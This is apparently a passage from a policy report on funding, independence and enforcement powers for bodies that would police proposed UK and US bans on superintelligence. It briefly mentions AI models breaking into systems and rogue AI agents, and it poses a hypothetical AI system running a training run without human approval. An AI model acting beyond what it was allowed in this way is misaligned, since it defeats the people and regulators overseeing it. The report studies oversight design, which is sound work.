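The draft gives the Home Secretary other expensive work. At least twice a year, the government would have to rewrite or confirm its assessment of the required precautions, hold a ministerial meeting with other countries and rehearse its plans for a superintelligence emergency, which must cover the armed forces, intelligence services and police. If money ran short, a minister could cut inspections more easily than this other work, because inspections are the only part the draft leaves optional.

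### Money that politicians vote each year

The simplest way to fund a monitoring body is through general taxation. Everyone benefits if the ban works, and the body can start before it has set up a system for charging companies. But its funding then depends on how worried politicians are when they set the budget.

Spending plans from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. With inflation at 2%, the final year's £60 million would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a cut of a sixth over a period when the institute's work was bound to grow.

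After the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the Institute on 24 October. Spread over the three financial years from April 2027, that would raise its budget to £100 million a year. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The government found this money within months of a scandal and could withdraw it after a few years without incidents, even though the lack of incidents might mean that the inspectors were doing their job.

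Reorganisation is another danger for a body funded by a government department. When Burnham's government decided to disband DSIT in July 2026, Lord Tarassenko warned the Lords that setting up a replacement would take 12 months, Computer Weekly reported. He called that an eternity in AI, equivalent to three generations of frontier models, and asked ministers to maintain the AI Security Institute's momentum. The government's page for the Institute now places it in the Cabinet Office.

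In the United States, creating a department and paying for it are separate decisions. An authorisation is a law that sets up a body or programme and often states how much Congress may later give it. An appropriation is a law that lets the body spend money from the Treasury, usually for one year. Congress often appropriates much less than it has authorised. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion.

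Sanders and Casar have publicised their proposed department's powers but not its cost. The department could not hire anyone with any money their bill authorised until Congress passed an appropriation and the president signed it. The pause on advanced AI depends on the department's staffing, so a committee that wanted a permanent pause could achieve one by withholding the money. More probably, companies losing revenue would press Congress to fund the department quickly or, more cheaply, to repeal the pause.

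Congress can protect a regulator from neglect and annual budget fights by funding it permanently, but this gives less protection against a hostile government. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 financial crisis and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request its next payment, and in July Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half.

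### Charging the companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an example of how an industry can be made to pay for its own inspectors. A 2019 law requires the NRC to recover nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded activities. In the 2024 fiscal year, Congress expected fees to provide about $794 million of the agency's $944 million budget. Companies pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus a little over $300 an hour for work such as reviewing their applications.

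A similar system for AI would make developers pay for monitoring the risk they create. If eight developers split $100 million equally, each would pay $12.5 million, a small expense for a frontier developer. But fees might make the monitoring body too close to the companies that fund it, as the next section discusses.

Charging fees does not fully protect a regulator from politics. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends the fees it collects to the Treasury and can't spend them until Congress appropriates the money. During the government shutdown of October 2013, the NRC used up its leftover funds and sent home more than 90% of its staff, although the power companies still owed their fees. Resident inspectors stayed at the reactors. A law on AI inspections should also keep resident inspectors at work during a shutdown, and should let the monitoring body hold at least a year's fees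 in reserve.

The number of companies paying can also fall. The United States had 104 operating reactors in 2012 and about 94 in 2024, so fewer owners shared costs that don't fall in proportion. Congress has responded to complaints by capping reactors' annual fees and reducing the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors. A ban on superintelligence would have this problem from the start, because its purpose is to stop some of the work on which companies would be charged fees. If three of eight developers gave up frontier training, the other five would have to pay $20 million each. The monitoring body would still have to watch the three that had left, in case they had not stopped.

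Britain's embryology regulator raises most of its income from fees on fertility treatment. When clinics stopped treating patients for several weeks in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, it still had to supervise them and pay its staff. An AI monitor that charged for each approved training run would lose its income during a pause, when it most needed to look for secret runs. Charging a flat annual fee instead would avoid that loss.

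A levy on compute would spread the cost more widely. If a country had five million H100s or equivalent chips, an annual charge of $20 a chip would raise $100 million. Twenty dollars is eight hours' rent for a chip that costs about $31,000, so few owners would move abroad or hide their chips to avoid it. The monitoring body could bill owners from the register it already had, and the tax authorities would have a reason to check that the register was accurate.

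The levy would charge a hospital that analyses scans at the same rate as a company training a frontier model. That unfairness hardly matters at $20 a chip, and the choice of unit matters more. A fixed charge for each physical chip would raise less as owners replaced old chips with fewer, faster ones, while a charge based on computing power would raise more as chips improved. Charging for computing power is better if inspectors want to repeat parts of training runs, since their costs would rise as well. A government that came to depend on the revenue might resist lowering the limits on compute, so the law should let it collect only what the monitoring costs.

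Companies can also pay in kind. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also get £100 million from the government. Credits are useful to a laboratory that wants to run a company's models, but they would be a poor way to fund an inspectorate, because it couldn't pay salaries with them and a company could threaten to withdraw them during a dispute.

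Fines are the least reliable source of funding for monitoring. A fine on a large developer under ControlAI's draft might exceed ten years of the AI Security Institute's budget, but the money would normally go to the government's general account. An inspectorate that depended on fines would also have no income if every company obeyed the law.

### Contributions from states

Member states usually fund international inspectors through assessed contributions, which are compulsory payments set by a formula. The IAEA and the OPCW adapt their formulas from the United Nations scale, which is based largely on national income. For 2025–2027, the UN scale sets the American share at 22% and the Chinese share at about 20%.

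Compulsory payments often arrive late. Since the 1980s the United States has paid much of what it owes the UN system late in the year it is due, or afterwards, because it takes the money from its next annual budget. When a large contributor pays late, an agency has to borrow from its reserves or postpone work. In 2018, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a reserve fund after unpaid contributions had threatened their meetings and the jobs of the three staff in their support unit. The shortfall was small for any government, since the convention's whole budget was less than $2 million.

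The usual penalty for not paying is weak. Members of the IAEA and the OPCW can lose their vote if they fall two years behind on their contributions. That may embarrass a small country, but taking away the American or Chinese vote would wreck the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose. If the two countries split the cost equally, either could also halve the inspectors' income by not paying.

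Even members that pay on time may refuse to pay more. Governments held the IAEA's regular budget roughly level in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, while the amount of nuclear material it had to check kept growing. An AI inspectorate's work could outgrow a flat budget much sooner.

Voluntary payments can fill a funding gap quickly. In 2015 the IAEA estimated that monitoring the nuclear agreement with Iran would cost €9.2 million a year, and it asked members for donations until it could put part of the cost into its regular budget. They paid, and the IAEA ran some of the most intensive inspections in its history. But Iran's programme was then one of the world's most urgent security problems, which may have made members more willing to pay. An AI treaty should instead require members to pay a year in advance, so that inspectors can keep working while governments argue over a late payment.

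### Why the British bill needs a minister's consent

ControlAI's draft contains no clause on funding, fees or a levy, so the Home Office would have to pay for inspections out of its own budget. The Home Secretary could not charge developers for them unless the bill authorised it. In *Attorney General v Wilts United Dairies* (1922), the House of Lords ruled that the government had acted unlawfully when it charged a dairy company twopence a gallon for a licence to buy milk, because Parliament had not authorised the charge.

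Even without fees, the bill would need the government's support for its spending. Under a rule dating from the early eighteenth century, the House of Commons considers new public spending only when the government asks for it. A bill that would cause such spending therefore needs a money resolution, a short motion that only a minister can propose. MPs normally vote on it straight after second reading. Without it, the committee that examines the bill line by line can't consider the parts that cost money.

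Governments usually propose a money resolution once MPs have voted for a private member's bill at second reading, even when the government dislikes the bill, but nothing forces them to. In December 2017, MPs gave a second reading to a bill by the Labour MP Afzal Khan that would have changed the plan for redrawing constituencies. Theresa May's government refused to propose a money resolution. The bill's committee met for months but could do little except debate whether to adjourn, and the bill never became law.

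Ministers oppose Sobel's bill, so they could treat it the same way. He could avoid needing a resolution by removing everything that required new spending, but that would include the inspectors. A levy on compute would impose a charge on the public, so it would need another motion, called a ways and means resolution, and only a minister can propose that too.

A money resolution would permit the Home Secretary to spend money but would not provide it. Parliament votes each year on the cash a department needs, as DSIT's budget papers explain for DSIT's own spending. The Home Office would have to fund the inspectors from the same total as the police and the immigration service. Ministers who had accepted the ban reluctantly could leave it in force and fund only a handful of inspectors.

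## Keeping the monitor independent of companies and ministers

Ministers who control an inspectorate's money and staff can weaken it without repealing the law it enforces. Companies can weaken it too if inspectors depend on them for information, income or future jobs. Legislatures try to prevent this by legally protecting the inspectorate's appointments, budget and decisions from outside direction, which is called formal independence. Practical independence, the ability to reach and act on findings that companies or ministers dislike, is harder to write into a statute.

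Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has a good deal of formal independence, but in January 2025 ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth pushed out its chair, Marcus Bokkerink. They made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, interim chair.

Legal protection seems to help regulators stay independent, on average. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop (2013) studied how Western European governments appointed the heads of regulators, and found less political interference where the law gave the agency more protection. Martino Maggetti (2007) found that such protection was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. These findings are compatible, because a law can make interference less likely without ruling it out.

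Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator drifts towards serving the interests of those it regulates. It rarely involves bribery. Capture is easy to allege, but a regulator that sides with a company may simply agree with it on the evidence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2013 book on the subject, therefore want anyone who alleges capture to show that the industry pushed policy away from the public interest.

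### Depending on the company for information

In 2009 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling in America, accepted BP's plan for dealing with an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan included walruses among the sensitive local wildlife, though none live there, and listed a turtle expert who had died in 2005 as a contact. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A better plan would not have prevented the blowout, but since MMS missed such obvious errors, it probably wasn't checking the harder parts of the plan either.

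External evaluators, which test a developer's AI models or examine its safety practices, depend on the developer even more. The developer usually decides which version they test, for how long, with what tools and how much they may publish. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it reported that it had relatively little time and expected that more work would have produced better performance from the model. Evaluators who complain too much may be refused access to the next model. Government institutes that test by agreement with developers have the same problem.

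A legal right of access would prevent companies from threatening to shut inspectors out. Inspectors would still need a company's engineers to explain how its systems worked, so they should also collect data the company doesn't control, such as records of electricity use and chip sales.

### Fees and auditors

The best evidence on whether fees corrupt a regulator comes from drug regulation. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications, and the fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost. In return, the FDA accepts decision deadlines, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years.

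Carpenter and colleagues (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a drug later came off the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are withdrawn. FDA staff disputed the data and said their own analysis did not support the conclusion. Carpenter and other colleagues defended the conclusion in a 2012 study.

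Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) studied 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. In up to 16 years of follow-up, about 27 in every 100 drugs approved after the fee law received a new severe warning or left the market, compared with 21 in every 100 approved before it. Better monitoring of side effects could explain part of the difference.

Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approval had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs. By that estimate, patients gained overall from the arrangement, even if it let some bad drugs through.

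None of these studies separates the effects of the fees from those of the deadlines, but the deadlines look more dangerous. A monitoring body could therefore charge developers a flat annual fee without much risk, provided that the companies had no say over how quickly it worked. Under the American bill, developers waiting for charters would ask for a time limit. If Congress agreed to one, a missed deadline should count as a refusal. The benefit that Philipson and colleagues found is less relevant here, because approving a superintelligence by mistake could do far more damage than approving a bad drug.

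Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest, because the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, the researchers left some plants under the usual system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the usual system often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that exceeded the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

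AI policy has mostly started with the kind of audit system Gujarat had before its reform. The White House Accord leaves the companies that signed it to hire their own auditors. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte has drafted a federal framework that defines "independent verification organizations", according to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Whether these organisations are independent will depend on who selects and pays them. A regulator could copy Gujarat by collecting a levy, assigning auditors at random and repeating one audit in ten itself.

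Non-profit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free use of their models and computing credits. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time OpenAI announced its record score on the test in December 2024. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders could not judge the score properly without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test.

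### Staff who come from the industry and go back

A month after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that staff at the Minerals Management Service office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted hunting trips and football tickets from oil companies. One inspector visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it and reported no violations.

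Some inspectors who want a job in the industry may still enforce the rules strictly. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases. On average, those who later left for private law firms had been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show their skill, though some groups of leavers showed signs of leniency. Patent examiners seem to do worse. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that they granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

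Inspectors at a frontier developer would be more like the patent examiners. A lawyer can impress many possible employers by winning a hard case, but there are only a few frontier developers, and the one under inspection may be the most likely to offer the inspector a job.

People already move between government and AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of its American counterpart, went to Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. These moves mean that many of the people able to judge Anthropic have worked for it or a competitor, or could expect to, though they don't show that anyone did their public job badly.

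Staff who own shares in AI companies are a simpler problem. A former OpenAI engineer who joined the monitor and still owned OpenAI stock would lose money by stopping one of the company's training runs. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, so the engineer would have to sell the stock or stay out of the case. Selling shares in a private company can take months, so the monitor would have to allow for that when hiring.

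Cooling-off periods, which restrict what officials may do after they leave, also exist in general law. Senior American officials may not lobby their old department for one or two years, depending on rank, but they can take a job with a company they regulated. British rules can delay an appointment for up to two years but are hard to enforce. A two-year ban on working for any frontier developer would be stronger, but few engineers would accept it without compensation. If 12 of the 48 resident inspectors in the earlier illustration left each year, and the government paid each of them $200,000 a year to stay out of the industry for two years, it would be paying 24 people at any one time. The total cost would be $4.8 million a year, which is a small amount to spend on removing the most obvious reason for inspectors to go easy on a company.

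### Letting the company check itself

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out some safety checks on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees authorized to do these checks. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

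Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. A House committee later found that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

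The FAA's mistake was to delegate checks on a new and safety-critical system without keeping track of how it changed. Delegation did not cause the design fault, and no regulator could employ enough engineers to repeat every calculation for a new airliner. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf and forbidding managers to interfere with those people.

A Department of Artificial Intelligence could easily end up with the same arrangement, because the cheapest way to review a model is to read the developer's own test results. Relying on those results would be acceptable for a routine update, but the department should run the tests itself for the precursor abilities and for any model that turned out more capable than predicted in its plan.

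Inspectors could also accidentally delegate their judgement to the company they were inspecting. If they used Claude to search Anthropic's code for banned research, for example, Anthropic's own product would determine what they saw. They should use a model from another developer or one they had trained themselves, and plant known violations in the files to measure how many it found.

### Governments that want their companies to win

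From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1965 a study for the commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 45,000 people, more than ten times the worst figure in its public study of 1957. The commission withheld the new study until 1973, when it faced a lawsuit for the papers. Around 1970, tests on a small model suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. Some of the commission's own scientists said at public hearings that its safety rules were inadequate.

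Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to a separate agency. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had a similar conflict, since it collected billions of dollars a year from the oil companies whose rigs it inspected. The Obama administration split it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

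Separation helps a regulator stay independent but does not guarantee it. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let the owner keep running it until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the company money, a finding the NRC's chairman disputed.

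Today's AI bodies resemble the commission before the split. The American centre that tests models belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose job is to promote American business, and the EU's AI Office both promotes and polices the industry. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Forkast reported that all G20 members endorsed principles the same month that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI, and that two of Trump's officials co-hosted the meeting where the principles were drawn up.

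Both bills would avoid a dual mandate on paper, since the American department would have only safety duties and the Home Secretary isn't responsible for economic growth. But the department's head and the Home Secretary would each sit in a cabinet with colleagues who are responsible for growth. In a September release that appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar complained that Trump wants to encourage superintelligence. Yet Casar's bill would let the president choose who enforces the ban.

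Another of Sanders's bills would make the conflict worse. It would place half the stock of the largest AI companies in a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. If an order to stop frontier training reduced the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, the public would lose $700 billion on paper, and the president would hear about that loss long before hearing from the inspectors.

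### What Trump v. Slaughter allows

The United States usually distanced a regulator from the White House by putting it under a commission of several members, often from both parties, whom the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the five-member Federal Trade Commission, without giving such a reason, the ABA Journal reported. Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

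The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone leading an agency that exercises it. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect such commissioners from dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), an agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them in federal court.

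The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition, and it would write rules and license companies, so the president could almost certainly remove its commissioners at will.

The ruling doesn't affect the department in the Sanders–Casar bill, because presidents could already dismiss cabinet secretaries. But it rules out the obvious improvement of replacing the secretary with commissioners protected from dismissal. Sanders's wealth-fund bill proposes a seven-member commission, with nominees drawn from a bipartisan list from Congress. The list might influence whom a president appoints, but it wouldn't stop the president from dismissing them later.

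Congress still has options. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members before an agency can act, or more than a simple majority for decisions. Suppose a five-member AI commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to grant a charter. If the president dismissed the other two, the remaining three could not grant any charters, so companies waiting for them would have a strong interest in getting the seats filled.

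Applying the same rule to inspections would let a president stop them all by emptying two seats. Congress should therefore require the larger majority only for decisions that relax control, such as granting a charter or raising a compute limit, and let any single commissioner start an inspection. Even that would not fully protect the inspectors, because the Court left open how far Congress can shield lower-ranking officials, and the ruling may also affect civil service protections.

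An adviser has a better claim to protection from dismissal than a regulator. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates has executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), though his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve. Congress could try giving the bill's scientific advisory board fixed terms and the right to publish its advice. Courts have not yet ruled on whether that would work.

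Congress could also create its own watchdog. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The president can't dismiss its head, who serves for 15 years. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) bars Congress from giving such an office the power to carry out laws. The watchdog could therefore count the department's inspections and report which data centres had gone months without one, but it could not send anyone to stop a training run.

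Britain has more freedom, because Parliament could create an AI regulator with protected commissioners and no court could strike down the law. ControlAI's draft does not use that freedom. It would let the Home Secretary still exercise any powers he or she had delegated to another body.

### The fear of a political weapon

Justin Haskins makes the opposite complaint in *Bern notice*, published by the conservative outlet *The Blaze*. He warns that officials who decide which advanced models may exist could favour well-connected companies or promote an ideology. He would rather spread the power among the states, because capturing one state's regulator does less harm than capturing the only federal one.

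His fear is reasonable. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic went to court. An administration that also controlled the company's charter could have threatened to shut it down.

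However, leaving the job to the states would not work for a ban. A developer could train its model in the most permissive state, and a superintelligence built in Nevada would be no less dangerous to California. Haskins acknowledges that 50 sets of rules would cause problems for companies, but he doesn't address this loophole.

A better answer is to give the agency less to decide. It should judge only whether a system crosses a published technical line, not a chatbot's politics or a model's economic value. It should apply the same tests to every developer and give written reasons that a court can review. If the agency approved one company's model and rejected a competitor's with the same test results, the competitor could use those reasons to prove unequal treatment. Companies would also find it harder to capture the agency, because secret favours are difficult to grant under public criteria.

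### Whether inspectors can keep their distance

Many people in the industry would object that inspectors kept at a distance from companies would know too little about the work they inspect. Frontier developers change their methods every few months and publish few details, and someone who has never trained a large model may not recognise a banned experiment. METR learned about Anthropic's acceleration by spending 11 weeks with the company's internal data.

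Working inside a company can make a monitor less independent. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had examiners inside the largest banks but missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why. Beim found that the examiners were too deferential to the banks, and one official told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would work in similar conditions, without the legal powers that bank examiners had.

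Resident inspectors should learn the developer's systems and report what they see, but colleagues at headquarters, who have no daily contact with the developer's staff, should decide how to respond. The reports should go to headquarters before the company sees them, or the company will negotiate over the wording.

Rotating inspectors also limits the friendships they form with company staff. The NRC generally moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. That is too long for AI, where a company's staff and technology can change completely in three. But if a new inspector needs six months to learn a developer's systems, that takes up a sixth of a three-year posting and half of a one-year posting. Postings of two or three years seem about right, with staggered departures so that the whole team never changes at once.

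### Which safeguards the bills contain

Neither proposal has much protection against capture. In their summary, Sanders and Casar promise an expert board to give "independent" advice, but they mention no fixed terms, protected funding, special cooling-off rules or inspector general. The British draft has none of these.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | UK draft | US bill, as its sponsors summarise it | Main weakness |
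|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Dismissal for unwelcome findings | None | None mentioned | Can't bind a US president after *Slaughter* |
| Multi-year funding | Budget cuts as punishment | None | None mentioned | A later legislature can reverse it |
| Cooling-off periods | Leniency in the hope of a job | General civil service rules only | General federal law only | Deters recruits unless they are paid |
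| Rotating inspectors | Loyalty to the company's staff | None | None mentioned | Loses knowledge of the systems |
| Published findings | Quiet suppression of bad news | Partial | None mentioned | Details may expose secrets or help violators |
| Outside inspector general | Failures by the monitoring body itself | None | None mentioned | A US president can dismiss one inside the executive branch |
| Expert board | Dependence on the company's explanations | None | Yes | Its advice isn't binding |

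The British draft does best on openness. The Home Secretary would have to publish the register of designated compute suppliers and could not remove a company from it without a vote in Parliament. This would stop a minister from quietly removing a favoured cloud company, though the minister could still choose never to designate it. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies, would see the full emergency plans.

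Little in the draft would show Parliament whether inspectors were doing their job. The only annual report it requires is about international risks and negotiations. After an inspection, the Home Secretary "may" disclose general conclusions but does not have to. A government that wanted to protect a British developer could therefore keep a damaging test result secret without breaking any rule. Parliament should require an annual count of inspections, refusals of entry and unresolved violations, along with every case in which a minister overruled an inspector's recommendation, all of which can be reported without revealing how the tests work.

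Fixed terms and multi-year funding would be the most valuable additions in Britain, where they could take full legal effect. In the United States, publication and a watchdog that answers to Congress would probably help more. An inspector general inside the department could also help, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's did over the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. But Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in a single night in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors.

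The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who checks how Britain's intelligence agencies and police use surveillance, is a useful model for monitoring secret work. The commissioner can read classified files and writes an annual report, and the prime minister normally can't dismiss the commissioner without a vote in both Houses of Parliament. An equivalent for AI could read the test results that the public can't see and tell Parliament whether the minister's summary of them was honest.

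## What happens when a violation is found, at home or abroad

Suppose an engineer tells the police that her employer, a British AI company, is letting an AI system design and manage a training run without human approval. The run uses 10,000 H100 chips and started ten days ago. At the speed assumed earlier, it will pass the American bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in another 19 days. Officials have to stop the run before then, secure the evidence and make sure nobody keeps the model.

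### The British powers, step by step

Section 27 of ControlAI's draft lets the Home Secretary serve a preservation notice on anyone whose data or equipment may be relevant to an investigation. The engineer's call would probably be enough to justify one. The notice forbids the company from deleting or altering anything listed in it. If the model is listed, the company may have to stop training, because every training step changes the model's parameters. But the company could argue that saving a copy was enough.

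The notice also gives the company a chance to send the model abroad before inspectors arrive. A model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit connection can transfer in under six minutes, so inspectors should arrive at the same time as the notice.

The Home Secretary would stop the run by serving a suspension notice under section 26. To do so, the Home Secretary must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to a superintelligence. The notice must state its grounds, but the Home Secretary can choose how long it lasts and never has to review it.

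An emergency direction under section 29 can stop a company that has broken no law. The Home Secretary must reasonably believe that one of the company's AI systems has a precursor skill, such as hacking, at or near a level that threatens national security, and must consider whether a less restrictive measure would work. The direction must set out the evidence or assessment behind it, and it expires after six months unless the Home Secretary reviews it and gives Parliament reasons for renewing it. An ordinary suspension notice has fewer safeguards, so a minister who could allege a breach would probably use that instead. The Home Secretary also cannot issue emergency directions until regulations list the precursor skills.

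None of these powers lets officials switch anything off. Ignoring a notice or direction carries a maximum sentence of two years, the same as obstructing an inspector, so an executive who already faces a possible life sentence for the training run has little more to lose by letting it finish. The Home Secretary could ask the High Court for an injunction, but the company might ignore that too.

Officials could go to the owner of the chips instead, but the draft limits who can be given orders. An emergency direction can go only to a system's developer or operator, and a suspension notice only to someone who has broken the Act or is likely to. A cloud company that rented out its chips innocently could receive neither. Once officials had told it what its customer was doing, though, it would risk prosecution for helping, so most cloud companies would cut the customer off quickly. If the developer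 owns its data centre, there is no cloud company to do this, so Parliament should let police and inspectors disconnect a site that ignores a notice.

Prosecution would take much longer. The Crown Court in England and Wales had nearly 80,000 open cases in September 2025, and a trial about AI research would need months of preparation. If the jury convicted, section 17 would require the judge to consider each defendant's seniority and control over the work, any steps they took to reduce the risk, and their cooperation with the authorities.

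The judge would then have to order the forfeiture of everything relevant to the offence, including the model, its training data, the code, the research records, the chips and all copies. The judge would also have to order their destruction, except for items the court needs as evidence or for an investigation. The draft doesn't exempt other people's property, so an innocent cloud company could lose 10,000 chips worth about $310 million. A court would probably try to avoid that result, since the European Convention on Human Rights protects property.

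A bigger problem is that forfeiture depends on a conviction. If the jury acquits, or prosecutors drop the case to protect a secret test, the court can't order the model's destruction under section 17. The Home Secretary could try to use an emergency direction, which can require "such other steps" as are necessary and proportionate. But the company would object that a six-month power can't justify permanent destruction. Britain already lets the High Court confiscate the proceeds of crime without a conviction. Parliament could create a similar procedure for dangerous models, with a judge deciding on the balance of probabilities.

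### Appeals and secret evidence

The draft provides no appeal against these orders. A company would have to ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the minister acted lawfully. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it, so a slow case would usually favour the government. In December 2022, for example, ministers used the National Security and Investment Act to order LetterOne, an investment firm with Russian founders, to sell a British broadband company. The High Court rejected LetterOne's challenge almost two years later.

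At an early hearing, a judge might suspend the order if the government can give only vague grounds for it and the company is losing millions of pounds a day. The Justice and Security Act 2013 partly solves this problem by letting the government show secret evidence to the judge in civil cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, challenges the evidence on the company's behalf but can't normally discuss it with the company.

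Criminal courts can't use that procedure. In *R v H* (2004), the House of Lords held that if withholding secret material would make a trial unfair, prosecutors must disclose it or abandon the case. Evidence from a secret test might therefore be enough to stop a training run but not to convict the people responsible. An AI ban should let companies appeal quickly to judges who can see secret evidence, and keep the order to stop in force until the judges rule.

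American law also allows the government to act first and hold a hearing later. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately. But a judge could suspend an order against an AI company. A temporary restraining order usually lasts no more than 14 days, but in that time 10,000 H100s could complete almost half of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets judges replace secret documents with summaries, though they may dismiss the charges if the summaries aren't enough for a fair trial.

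### The American bill and the narrower kill switch

The American ban would let the new department order that a dangerous system be disconnected, modified or disabled, and would back those orders with heavy penalties. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, as well as assets and intellectual property connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, lists a harsher penalty, the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines this as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The version of 23 September kept this penalty, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

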